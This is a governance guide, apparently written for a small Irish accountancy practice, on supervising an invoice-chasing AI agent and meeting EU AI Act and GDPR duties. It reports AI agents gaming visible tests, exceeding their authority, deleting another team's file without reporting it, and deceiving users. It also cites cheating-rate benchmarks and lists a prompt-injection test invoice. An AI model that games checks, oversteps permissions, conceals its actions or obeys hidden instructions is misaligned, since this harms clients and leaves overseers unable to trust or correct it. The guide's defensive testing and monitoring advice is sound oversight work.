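Rule 5 of the practice's policy requires partner A to sign a sheet before AI can act on client information without a person checking first. This applies, for example, to the agent in the bookkeeping package that chases unpaid invoices. A firm should first decide whether the task is suitable. Koch and Wellbrock recommend tasks that are frequent, digital and easy to verify, and where a mistake does limited damage. They advise against starting with employment or salary decisions, large payments or legal commitments. Chasing invoices meets these criteria, but ranking job applicants doesn't. A firm that changes the purpose of a bought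 tool may also take on a provider's duties under the AI Act.

| Item | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Office manager, or partner A when the manager is away |
| Permissions | Its own login; reads invoices, payments and clients' email addresses; drafts reminders; can't change the accounts or open payroll and tax files |
| Test cases | Twelve invented invoices, four of them held back until the end |
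| Spending limit | €20 a month, after which the agent stops |
| Log | Each draft, the invoice behind it and who approved it; the office manager reads it weekly |
| Way to stop it | A switch in the settings that the office manager, both partners and the contractor have each tried |

An agent's permissions probably matter most. *Reward Hacking in the Wild*, a website that collects complaints about AI agents, lists 3,607 incidents. The site's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* reports that 43% of the incidents involve "overeagerness", roughly doing more than the user wanted, and 17% involve destructive actions. Only 6% involve cheating to appear successful. Users reported no damage or recoverable damage in 79% of the incidents, and severe harm in 3%. Nobody has verified the reports, and many come from websites for programmers, whose agents can delete files. Even so, denying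 an agent access to payroll files prevents it from changing or sharing them without being asked.

The agent also needs its own login. If it uses the office manager's, nobody can tell later which of them sent a reminder. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Koch and Wellbrock cite, 68% of organisations couldn't clearly tell people's actions from agents' actions.

The test cases should cover situations that would embarrass the practice as well as ordinary late payments. Useful ones include:

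- a client who paid yesterday
- a payment entered against the wrong account
- a client who disputes the bill
- a client who has agreed to pay in instalments
- two clients with the same name
- an invoice addressed to someone who has died
- an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to email the full client list.

An AI agent may learn to pass the tests instead of doing the job, so some test cases should stay hidden until the end. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that could see it also cheated. If the contractor builds an automation with an AI coding tool, the office manager should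 keep a few test cases off the computer, and the contractor should start a new session after a failed shortcut.

Many automations charge for each run, so an agent needs a spending limit unless it is part of a fixed subscription. Nearly half of the AI buyers in Pax8's survey received a bigger bill than they expected. For example, an automation that runs once a day at €0.40 costs about €12 a month. If a fault makes it restart every minute from six on Friday evening until nine on Monday morning, it runs 3,780 times and costs €1,512. An email alert would sit unread all weekend, so the limit has to stop the automation by itself.

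The log has to come from the software rather than from the agent's own summary of its actions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone. In five cases, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer inspection. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. A small firm therefore needs someone to read the log every week.

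SC Media's *AI adoption outpaces governance, creating risks for businesses* (2026) describes an ISACA poll in which 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could switch off an AI system if a security incident occurred. The poll wasn't limited to small firms. The practice can find out in five minutes by switching the agent off on its first day and checking that no more drafts appear.

At first the office manager should approve every reminder. Twenty good drafts in a row are weak evidence that the agent is reliable, because an agent that gets one in twenty wrong would do this 36% of the time. It would produce 60 good drafts in a row less than 5% of the time. If the practice sends 30 reminders a month, the office manager could check 60 in two months and, if all are good, let the agent send ordinary reminders without approval and refer anything unusual to the manager. The contractor should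 rerun the test cases whenever the supplier changes the model.

This procedure seems worth the effort for the practice. If writing a reminder takes five minutes, the agent saves up to 30 hours a year. Preparing the sheet and running the tests might take four hours, approving the first 60 drafts two hours, and reading the log for ten minutes a week nearly nine hours. That leaves about 15 hours saved in the first year. If an automation saved only an hour a month, the same procedure would take more time than the automation saved, and the practice would do better to leave the task to a person.

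### What to learn from other people's tests

A firm with 25 employees can test an agent on a dozen invoices but can't compare twenty AI models. The security company Gray Swan makes such comparisons and publishes the results. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using and finished the task without reporting the deletion.

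| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The developer's name is a poor guide, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. So the practice should ask the supplier of its bookkeeping package exactly which model the agent uses, and ask again at each quarterly check of the register.

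Small differences in cheating rates mean little. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the practice shouldn't reject a product only because its model scored 8% and a competitor's scored 4%. But the practice should not let a model that cheats in half of all runs send anything to clients unsupervised.

Results also depend on the test. MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, collects other testers' findings in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). METR found that an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one programming test. The coding company Cursor judged that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had looked up a known solution in 63% of its successes on another test. Newer Claude models may have improved, or Gray Swan's scenarios may offer fewer opportunities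 to cheat. AISI treats its own cheating rates as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

For an agent that reads incoming messages, such as suppliers' invoices, resistance to hidden instructions matters at least as much as honesty, so the agent needs to score well on tests of both. Models rank differently on the two tests. According to Faisal, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of hidden-instruction attacks.

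Gray Swan pays for its public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. None of its scenarios is likely to resemble the work of an Irish accountancy practice. A product's settings can also make a good model behave badly or limit the damage from a poor one. The scores can help the practice reject a model, but its own twelve invoices are better evidence for approving one. If the supplier won't name the model, the office manager should keep approving every reminder.

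## EU duties that already apply to firms using generative AI

An ordinary small firm that uses generative AI has only a few duties under the EU AI Act in December 2026. It has to support its staff's AI literacy, avoid a short list of banned uses, and label some of the pictures, videos and articles it publishes. Data protection law usually takes more work, because it applies whenever someone puts personal data into a prompt. The Act's heaviest duties, on high-risk systems, don't start until December 2027.

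### AI literacy before and after the Digital Omnibus

Article 4 of the AI Act, which covers AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 to every provider and deployer, regardless of the firm's size or the tool's risk. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that firms originally had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". The full amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), add that firms don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

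The duty covers staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI on the firm's behalf. For the Dublin practice, that includes temporary bookkeepers, and the IT contractor when running the practice's AI tools. The measures must suit people's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use AI, and the people affected by it. An office manager who uses a tool to rank job applicants therefore needs to know how its rankings could be unfair to some of them, but a bookkeeper who doesn't use the tool does not need to know this.

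Recital 8 of the Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, explains the change. Businesses had said that a strict duty wouldn't suit every kind of firm, and data indicated that it created an extra burden, particularly for smaller firms. The Commission must now publish practical examples of compliance, but the Omnibus sets no deadline.

*The EU just started enforcing AI Act Article 4* (2026), an article by the software vendor MuchSkills, describes the change as a move from an obligation of result to an obligation of effort. That exaggerates the change, because the words "to their best extent" already made the old duty largely one of effort. The new wording still helps a small firm, because it isn't in breach if staff do badly in a test after their training. The partners therefore have no legal reason to avoid testing them.

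### A record that shows compliance

Article 4 doesn't require a certificate, a particular course or a written record. But a firm that can't show what it did would struggle to convince an authority or a client that it did anything. One page is enough for the practice, with:

- the date and length of each session, and who attended
- the tasks that each group practised, and why those tasks suited them
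- the names of people who missed it, and when they will catch up
- a line for each new tool, with the date when someone explained it to its users.

After the two-hour training session, the office manager could write the page in half an hour and attach the exercises and the use policy. The practice already uses AI, so it shouldn't wait for the policy to take effect in January. A partner could spend 15 minutes this week telling staff which data they must keep out of chatbots, and record that as the first entry.

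### Whether a breach of Article 4 can be fined

Advice to businesses conflicts on this point. MuchSkills is right that Article 99, which sets the Act's fines, doesn't list Article 4. Article 99 sets fines for using a banned practice, breaching any of the duties it lists, and giving authorities false information. Most of the listed duties concern high-risk systems, but the list also includes the transparency duties in Article 50. The July 2026 law that rewrote Article 4 added an item to the list, but didn't add Article 4.

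The confusion probably comes from another part of Article 99, which requires member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act. These can be fines, warnings or non-monetary measures, so whether a firm can be fined for breaching Article 4 depends on national law.

Ireland has not done so in its general fining procedure. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for the Irish parliament, explains that an independent adjudicator decides on fines, and only for the breaches that Article 99 lists. Inspectors can also issue a contravention notice, which orders a firm to correct a breach, but not for breaches of Article 4. Parliament passed the bill without amendment, according to the law firm Matheson's note *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). The resulting statute, *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026*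 (Oireachtas, 2026), takes effect only from dates that the minister sets.

This procedure covers eleven Irish authorities, including the Data Protection Commission and the Workplace Relations Commission. The Central Bank and the consumer regulator have their own fining procedures, and the Central Bank can add its existing sanctions to the fines in Article 99. A firm that either of them supervises, such as an insurance broker, should check those rules. The EU's AI Office can fine breaches that Article 99 doesn't list, but it supervises the largest online platforms and companies that build systems on their own AI models, not small firms that use AI.

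The practice is therefore very unlikely to be fined for poor AI literacy alone, but other breaches could cost it much more. The maximum fine for an SME is the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide turnover. On the practice's turnover of €2.5 million, the maximum is €175,000 (7%) for a banned practice, €75,000 (3%) for breaching Article 50 and €25,000 (1%) for misleading an authority. Authorities consider negligence when they set the amount, so a firm that never trained anyone could be fined more. Under the general Irish procedure, a fine takes effect only once the High Court has confirmed or upheld it.

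### Banned uses that a small employer might meet

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI. The ban most likely to affect employers is the one on inferring people's emotions at work, which has exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice.

Few small firms would deliberately buy such a system, but one could come as a feature of another product. The browser extension that transcribes the practice's calls might include an option to rate how confident each speaker sounds, and the practice couldn't lawfully use that rating on its staff. A video interview tool that scores applicants' enthusiasm from their faces probably falls under the same ban. The ban doesn't cover a program that labels an email as angry from its words alone, because the program uses no biometric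 data.

A system that reads clients' emotions from their voices counts as high-risk, and the firm has to tell clients about it, but the workplace ban doesn't cover it. During a client call, however, the software would probably analyse the accountant's voice too, which the ban does cover, so the practice should switch the feature off.

Two more bans began on 2 December 2026. One covers AI that produces realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A firm using AI breaches these bans only if it uses a system for the purpose of producing such material. According to the recitals, the bans don't cover accidental generation, or lawful use of a tool whose supplier failed to build in proper safeguards. A clothes shop can still offer virtual try-on if the images don't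 expose intimate parts.

In an office, the most likely case is an employee using an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a colleague. The employer should treat this as serious misconduct, even though it didn't choose that use, and the employee may also have committed a crime.

### Who has which duty under Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires transparency about some AI systems and some of their output, and divides the duties between the company that supplies a system and the firm that uses it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain each duty with examples. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

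| Duty | Who has it | Main exception for businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | provider | it is obvious |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them | provider | routine editing, or changes that don't alter the meaning |
| Tell people that a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | deployer | none |
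| Label deepfakes | deployer | a lighter label for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | deployer | a person has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility |

All five duties now apply. Suppliers of generative systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, but the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that this extra time never applied to the other duties.

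### Chatbots and agents

If the practice buys a finished chatbot for its website and uses it unmodified, the supplier has to build in the notice. If the contractor builds one for the practice, the practice is the provider and has to supply both the notice and the machine-readable marks. It can rely on marks the underlying model already adds but remains responsible for them. Putting the practice's name on a bought chatbot could make it unclear who the provider is, so the partners should ask the supplier to confirm in writing that it is the provider.

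The notice has to appear in the conversation itself, no later than when it starts. The European Commission suggests the wording "You are interacting with an AI system". A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is a general statement that the website's services use AI. A single notice is usually enough, but a chatbot that gives financial advice probably needs to repeat it, and tax advice seems similar enough for the same to apply.

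The exception for obvious cases is narrow. A helpdesk chatbot on a public website doesn't qualify, even though most visitors have used one before. An internal assistant can qualify if its users are properly trained and know that it is AI, so the practice's training record would also be useful if the practice built such an assistant.

Agents have to disclose that they are AI and on whose behalf they act. The invoice agent in the practice's bookkeeping package doesn't need this notice while the office manager reads and sends each reminder, because the client is dealing with a person. Once the agent handles correspondence by itself, its messages should identify it as AI acting for the practice. The supplier has to design the agent to do that, but the office manager can easily check that it does by adding a thirteenth test case.

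### Pictures and videos

Small firms are most likely to face a labelling duty in their marketing, because the AI Act defines "deepfake" broadly. The definition covers AI-generated or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Content can meet this definition even if the firm doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

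The European Commission also interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a photorealistic picture of invented accountants would probably need a label if visitors might take them for the practice's staff. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "existing", and a court might disagree, but a label is easy to add.

| Needs a label | Doesn't need a label |
|---|---|
| a realistic avatar of the boss congratulating staff on the year's results | a cartoon version of an existing picture |
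| a product picture that makes the product look better than it is | a real product against a generated background, if the advert doesn't mislead |
| a generated video of a celebrity promoting a product | an obviously impossible scene, such as mice debating cheese |

People must be able to see or hear the label without special software, so the supplier's machine-readable mark cannot replace it. The label must be present when they first see or hear the content, so a label only at the start of a video may not be enough if people can join halfway through.

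A firm that commissions an advert from an agency isn't the deployer if it has no control over whether and how the agency uses AI. If the firm hires a freelancer to make the picture under its direction, the firm is the deployer and has to make sure the label appears.

### Published text

Most business writing needs no label, because the duty covers only text that a firm publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest, such as politics, public health, consumer safety or economic developments. It doesn't cover private correspondence or internal documents. Advice to a client is also exempt, since one of the Commission's examples is a consultant's AI-edited advice on complying with the law. Ordinary product descriptions are exempt too, unless they make claims about matters such as health or sustainability.

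An article about the Budget on the practice's website probably does count, because it tells the public about changes in tax. The practice can still publish it without a label if it meets two conditions:

- Someone who knows the subject has reviewed the substance and checked the facts. A spelling check, or a review by another AI system, doesn't count.
- A person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it, with its identity and contact details easy to find, for example in the website's legal information.

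The practice's policy already requires a qualified accountant to check every tax rule and figure before a client relies on it. This check meets most of what the exception requires, provided the accountant also checks the article's other facts. The exception no longer applies if someone asks a chatbot to rewrite the text after the review. If a system posted tax news automatically, every article would need a label.

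The partners could cover both kinds of content by adding a rule to version 2 of the policy:

> 11. Label every realistic picture, recording or video that we make with AI and publish. A qualified accountant must check the facts in an AI-drafted article before it goes on our website. Do not change the article with AI after this check.

Rule 7 of the policy, on telling clients when AI drafted most of a report, goes further than Article 50 requires.

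### The Code of Practice

Firms can show that they meet the marking and labelling duties by signing the voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, published in June 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's note *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as adequate proof of compliance.

A firm that doesn't sign the Code has to be able to explain its own methods. The European Commission recommends comparing those methods with the Code's in a gap analysis, and warns that authorities may ask non-signatories for more information. The Commission makes some allowance for SMEs, for example by considering a provider's resources when setting out how elaborate a chatbot's notice should be, but its recommendation of a gap analysis has no exemption for firms that publish only a few AI pictures a year.

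Signing the Code or writing a long analysis doesn't seem worthwhile for the practice. The office manager could compare the practice's labels with the Code's labelling measures once, write down any differences, and keep a copy of each labelled item. This should take about an hour. A marketing agency that produces AI images every day has a much better reason to sign.

### Personal data in a prompt

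The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, and firms have to comply with both. Typing a client's name and tax bill into a chatbot is processing personal data, just like typing them into a spreadsheet. The GDPR applies to this regardless of the firm's size or the prompt's length.

Suppose an accountant wants to use generative AI to help with an email explaining a client's tax bill. The practice first needs a legal basis for using the client's data. It probably has one already, because the client hired it to prepare and explain tax returns. Using the same data to generate marketing ideas would be a different purpose, which the practice would have to justify separately.

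The accountant should then enter only what the task requires. The chatbot needs the amounts and the dates, but not the client's personal public service number or medical receipts.

People also have a right to know who receives their data. The practice's engagement letter tells clients that it uses AI, but job applicants and the employees on a client's payroll never see that letter. The practice has to cover AI suppliers in the privacy notice it gives applicants. For payroll, the client normally has to inform its own employees, so the practice should tell the client which AI supplier is used.

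The output can be personal data as well. If a chatbot's summary wrongly states that a client missed a filing deadline, the firm has to correct or delete that statement once somebody notices the error.

The GDPR requires a written assessment before a firm starts any use likely to put people at high risk, which probably includes ranking job applicants. It also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, so the office manager can't let the ranking reject applicants automatically. Reading every CV, as the practice's register already requires, avoids that problem only if the manager is really willing to overrule the ranking.

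Labelling content under the AI Act doesn't exempt a firm from the GDPR. A firm that labels an AI video of an employee as artificial still needs a legal basis for using the employee's face and voice. In July 2026, the Commission and the EU's data protection authorities were still preparing joint guidance on how the two laws fit together.

### Ten uses in the Dublin practice

The table lists the seven uses in the practice's AI register and three more that it might try next. Article 4 of the AI Act applies to all ten. The middle column shows what else the Act requires of the practice itself in December 2026, and the last column gives the main data protection step. The practice also needs a data processing agreement with any supplier that handles personal data on its behalf.

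| Use | Other AI Act duty on the practice | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise Revenue guidance | none | nothing, if the prompt contains no personal data |
| Draft emails to clients | none | enter only the details the email needs |
| Look for payroll discrepancies | none | get the payroll client's authorisation |
| Transcribe client calls | none, with emotion features off | tell everyone on the call, and delete recordings on time |
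| Draft proposals for new clients | none | leave out personal details that the proposal doesn't need |
| Chase unpaid invoices with an agent | none; the supplier has to make the agent identify itself | limit what the agent can read |
| Rank job applicants | none yet | tell applicants, assess the risks, and have a person decide |
| Answer questions with a bought website chatbot | none; the supplier has to build in the notice | link to the privacy notice beside the chat |
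| Publish an article about the Budget | label it, or meet both conditions for human review | usually nothing |
| Publish a video of a partner's AI double | label it | have a legal basis for using the partner's face and voice |

Eight of the ten uses trigger no duties beyond those in Article 4 and data protection law, and one of these, the summary of public guidance, normally falls under Article 4 alone. Only the Budget article and the video involve a label.

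The count depends on the firm and on how it obtains its tools. If the contractor built the website chatbot for the practice, the practice would owe the provider's duties and the group of eight would fall to seven. An estate agent that generates pictures of furnished rooms would have to label its images far more often. Ranking job applicants is in the group of eight only because the duties on high-risk systems have not yet begun.

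## When a small firm's use counts as high-risk

Under the EU AI Act, a tool that ranks job applicants, evaluates staff or scores people's credit normally counts as high-risk, even if a person makes the final decision. From 2 December 2027, a firm that uses one will have to supervise it, keep its logs and tell the people it affects. For the Dublin practice, these duties and the related data protection work would take about 24 hours in the first year, while the tool would save at most eight hours of reading CVs. If the practice asked a general chatbot to rank the applicants instead, it might take on the much heavier duties of a provider, though the law is unclear on this.

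### Two routes into the category

Article 6 of the EU AI Act covers two kinds of high-risk system. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, if an outside body must assess the product. Software that reads X-rays at a dental clinic might be of this kind. The second is AI intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and essential services. Most small firms are more likely to encounter the second kind.

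The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret Article 6 as classifying a system by its intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Adding a human reviewer doesn't change that purpose, so it doesn't take a CV-ranking tool out of the high-risk category.

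The AI Act required guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May. It extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor. No final version had appeared by early December. The draft isn't binding, though the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow the guidelines.

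### Hiring, staff evaluation and credit

Annex III covers AI for recruiting or selecting people, including AI that targets job adverts, filters applications or evaluates candidates. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that compares CVs with a job description and lists the "top 5 candidates". The ranking feature in the Dublin practice's recruitment service does much the same. The category includes apprenticeships, so the practice's use would still be covered if it ranked only applicants for trainee posts. It also includes using AI to choose between freelancers.

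Job advertising can also involve high-risk AI, even if a firm buys no recruitment software. If the firm pays a social network to show a vacancy to users of a certain age or educational background, the targeting system is high-risk. An advert on an accountancy website that every visitor can see does not count as targeted.

AI used on existing staff is high-risk if it makes decisions on pay, promotion or dismissal, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance. The Commission describes a law firm whose system scores lawyers on billed hours, turnaround times and how quickly they answer emails, then uses the score to allocate clients. An accountancy practice could easily find a similar feature in its time-recording software. Allocating work by availability or a required qualification is not high-risk.

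Credit scoring is high-risk if it helps decide whether a person gets a loan or an essential service such as housing, electricity or a phone contract. A letting agency that scores prospective tenants with its own AI tool would be covered. If the letting agency only buys a score from a credit agency, the credit agency is probably the deployer, because in a Commission example a credit agency deploys the system and shares the scores with others.

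Annex III covers credit assessments only of natural persons, so assessing a limited company's credit is not high-risk. The Commission's draft is less clear about sole traders. It treats them as natural persons, but says that a credit score for an unincorporated business doesn't evaluate a natural person if the system uses only business data. That distinction will be hard to apply to a plumber who uses one bank account for the business and the household.

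| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | rank CVs, or score answers in an online test | schedule interviews, or confirm a professional membership with the official register |
| Staff evaluation | allocate clients by billed hours and response times | improve the wording of an appraisal that a manager has finished |
| Credit | score a person who wants a mortgage | detect forged bank statements, or help someone fill in a loan application |

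Accountants also have to check their clients for signs of money laundering. A firm that uses AI for these checks acts on its own behalf rather than for the police, so the system isn't high-risk under the law enforcement heading. The Commission uses an accounting firm as its example of this. The practice's invoice agent isn't high-risk as a credit scoring system either, because it only chases existing debts. Of the seven uses in the practice's AI register, only the ranking of job applicants is high-risk.

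### The exceptions and the limit on profiling

Article 6(3) exempts a system with an Annex III purpose if it poses no significant risk of harm, which requires at least one of four conditions. The system must be intended to:

- carry out a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
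- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing files.

None of these exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or health. A tool that scores CVs evaluates how well each applicant would suit the job, so it profiles them and remains high-risk. Simply sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it involves no judgement or prediction.

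The exceptions are narrow. A system used to write job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter decides on the tasks and qualifications and the AI only writes the text, but it is high-risk if the AI chooses the qualifications or also compares CVs with the description. A supplier can't avoid the rules by splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking parts, because the European Commission would assess the combined system.

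The provider decides whether an exception applies. It must document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council shortened the registration form in July 2026 but kept the duty to register. If a supplier tells the Dublin practice that its ranking feature is exempt, the office manager should ask which condition it relies on and why the feature doesn't count as profiling. Once the rules apply, the manager can also look up the system in the database.

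### Hiring with a product built for it

If the practice buys a recruitment product designed to rank CVs, the supplier is the provider and the practice is the deployer. The deployer has the duties in Article 26. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current text.

The practice has to use the product according to the supplier's instructions. If those instructions limit it to hiring experienced staff, for example, the office manager can't use it for trainee posts. The practice's policy already requires a one-page sheet before AI may rank people, and the manager could write that sheet from the instructions.

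The firm must assign human oversight to someone with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The office manager can already suspend any tool, but also needs the authority to interview a low-ranked applicant even if a partner prefers the top-ranked ones. A practical check is to read ten low-ranked CVs for each vacancy. If two of them belong on the shortlist, the ranking isn't good enough to use.

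The practice has to make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. It controls the job description, so the office manager should remove any requirement that isn't necessary for the job. Some products might let a firm upload the CVs of successful past employees as examples of good candidates. The practice shouldn't do this, because a dozen accountants hired by the same two partners are a poor sample of people who could do the job.

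The practice must monitor the product as the instructions describe and tell the supplier about problems. If the practice has reason to think the product endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used correctly, it must stop using the product and inform the supplier and the authority without undue delay. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the supplier. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a ranking that discriminates against mothers could be one.

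Forty applicants are too few to reveal most kinds of bias. The office manager could instead submit pairs of invented CVs that are identical except for a career break, a foreign qualification or a graduation date. A large difference in score would be a reason to stop and question the supplier, but similar scores wouldn't prove the tool is fair.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, requires otherwise. An online recruitment service may hold all the logs itself, so a firm should ask before buying whether it can export them.

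Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. This matters most for staff evaluation, but it might also apply to recruitment if the practice's employees apply for a vacancy. External applicants need a notice too, because Article 26 separately requires deployers to inform people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. One sentence in the job advert and another on the application form should be enough.

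The table estimates the work for four vacancies a year with 40 applicants each. It assumes that the supplier provides clear instructions and usable logs, and that reading a CV takes three minutes. All the figures are illustrative.

| Duty | What the practice does | Hours, first year | Hours, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | read them and write a one-page sheet; later, check for changes | 3 | 1 |
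| Competent human oversight | train the office manager and partner A for two hours each, later one; read ten low-ranked CVs per vacancy | 6 | 4 |
| Suitable input data | check the job description and criteria, half an hour per vacancy | 2 | 2 |
| Monitoring and incident reports | review the results, half an hour per vacancy; test invented CVs once a year | 3 | 3 |
| Keep logs | set up the export once; save the logs, 15 minutes per vacancy | 2 | 1 |
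| Tell workers | send one email | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tell applicants | write the notice; later, check it | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Article 26 in total** | | **17.5** | **11.5** |
| Data protection assessment | write it with the supplier's information; later, review it | 6 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **23.5** | **12.5** |

The last duty, cooperating with the authorities, takes no time unless an authority contacts the practice. A serious incident would add hours that are not in the table. The GDPR, rather than Article 26, requires the data protection assessment, so the practice probably has to do one already.

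The office manager would do 21.5 of the 23.5 hours of work, using nearly a quarter of the 92 hours the manager can spare for AI in a year. The practice receives only 160 CVs a year, which the manager could read in eight hours. Even in later years, the tool would have to replace the reading of at least 250 CVs to save any time. The practice should therefore switch off the ranking, which would also free it from the deployer's duties. A firm that received 2,000 applications for the same four vacancies would have a much better reason to do the paperwork, because the tool could save it up to 100 hours of reading.

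### Who needs a fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess, before they first use a high-risk system, how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment describes how, when and how often the deployer will use the system, who it could affect and harm, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The deployer must then notify the authority of the results.

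Most small private firms don't have to do this, because the duty covers only three groups:

- public bodies
- private organisations that provide public services
- deployers of AI for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

Article 27 doesn't require the Dublin practice to carry out an assessment. It does require one from a lender that scores borrowers, however small, and probably from a private care home that provides a public service. For private providers of public services, the duty isn't limited to the service itself, so as Article 27 is worded, the home would need an assessment to use AI to rank applicants for a job in its kitchen.

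Since July 2026, a firm that has already written a data protection assessment can refer to or copy its relevant parts. The EU's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire template for the rest.

### Hiring with a general chatbot

In the second version, the office manager pastes 40 CVs and a job description into the practice's business chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates. The practice's policy forbids this unless partner A has signed a sheet approving it. If partner A signs, it is unclear who the provider is.

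Article 25 makes a deployer the provider of a high-risk system in three cases:

- it puts its own name on a high-risk system
- it substantially modifies one
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't classified as high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third case expressly includes general-purpose systems such as chatbots. Whether it applies to the practice depends first on how the supplier describes the chatbot. The European Commission considers a chatbot to be intended for high-risk uses if it is offered for a broad range of tasks without consistent limits that exclude those uses. The supplier would then be the provider of a high-risk system, and the practice would only be the deployer. A supplier can't avoid this by banning hiring decisions in the small print if its advertising shows the chatbot screening CVs.

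If the supplier does exclude hiring clearly and consistently, the case for treating the practice as the provider is much stronger, because the practice has given the chatbot a purpose that the supplier ruled out and that Annex III lists. If the practice were not the provider, nobody would have a provider's duties for a system that helps decide who gets a job, and firms could avoid the high-risk rules by using a chatbot whose supplier excludes hiring.

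A serious counterargument is that the AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, and the office manager's prompt doesn't change the supplier's documents. The Act also has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use outside the intended purpose. On this reading, the practice has misused a system that isn't high-risk, so it has neither a provider's duties nor those in Article 26. Article 25 would still apply to a firm that did more, for example by building a CV-ranking assistant on top of the chatbot.

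| How the supplier describes the chatbot | Probable status | The practice's role |
|---|---|---|
| suitable for all kinds of work, with no clear exclusion of hiring | high-risk | deployer |
| excludes hiring in its terms, but advertises CV screening | high-risk | deployer |
| excludes hiring clearly and consistently | not high-risk as sold | disputed: provider, or a deployer misusing the tool |

In the disputed case, the result may depend on how established the use is. A single prompt looks more like misuse. If the office manager saves instructions for ranking CVs and uses them for every vacancy, the practice has in effect set up a recruitment system for its own use, which fits the wording of Article 25 quite well. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question. For now, partner A should assume that an authority could treat the practice as the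 provider.

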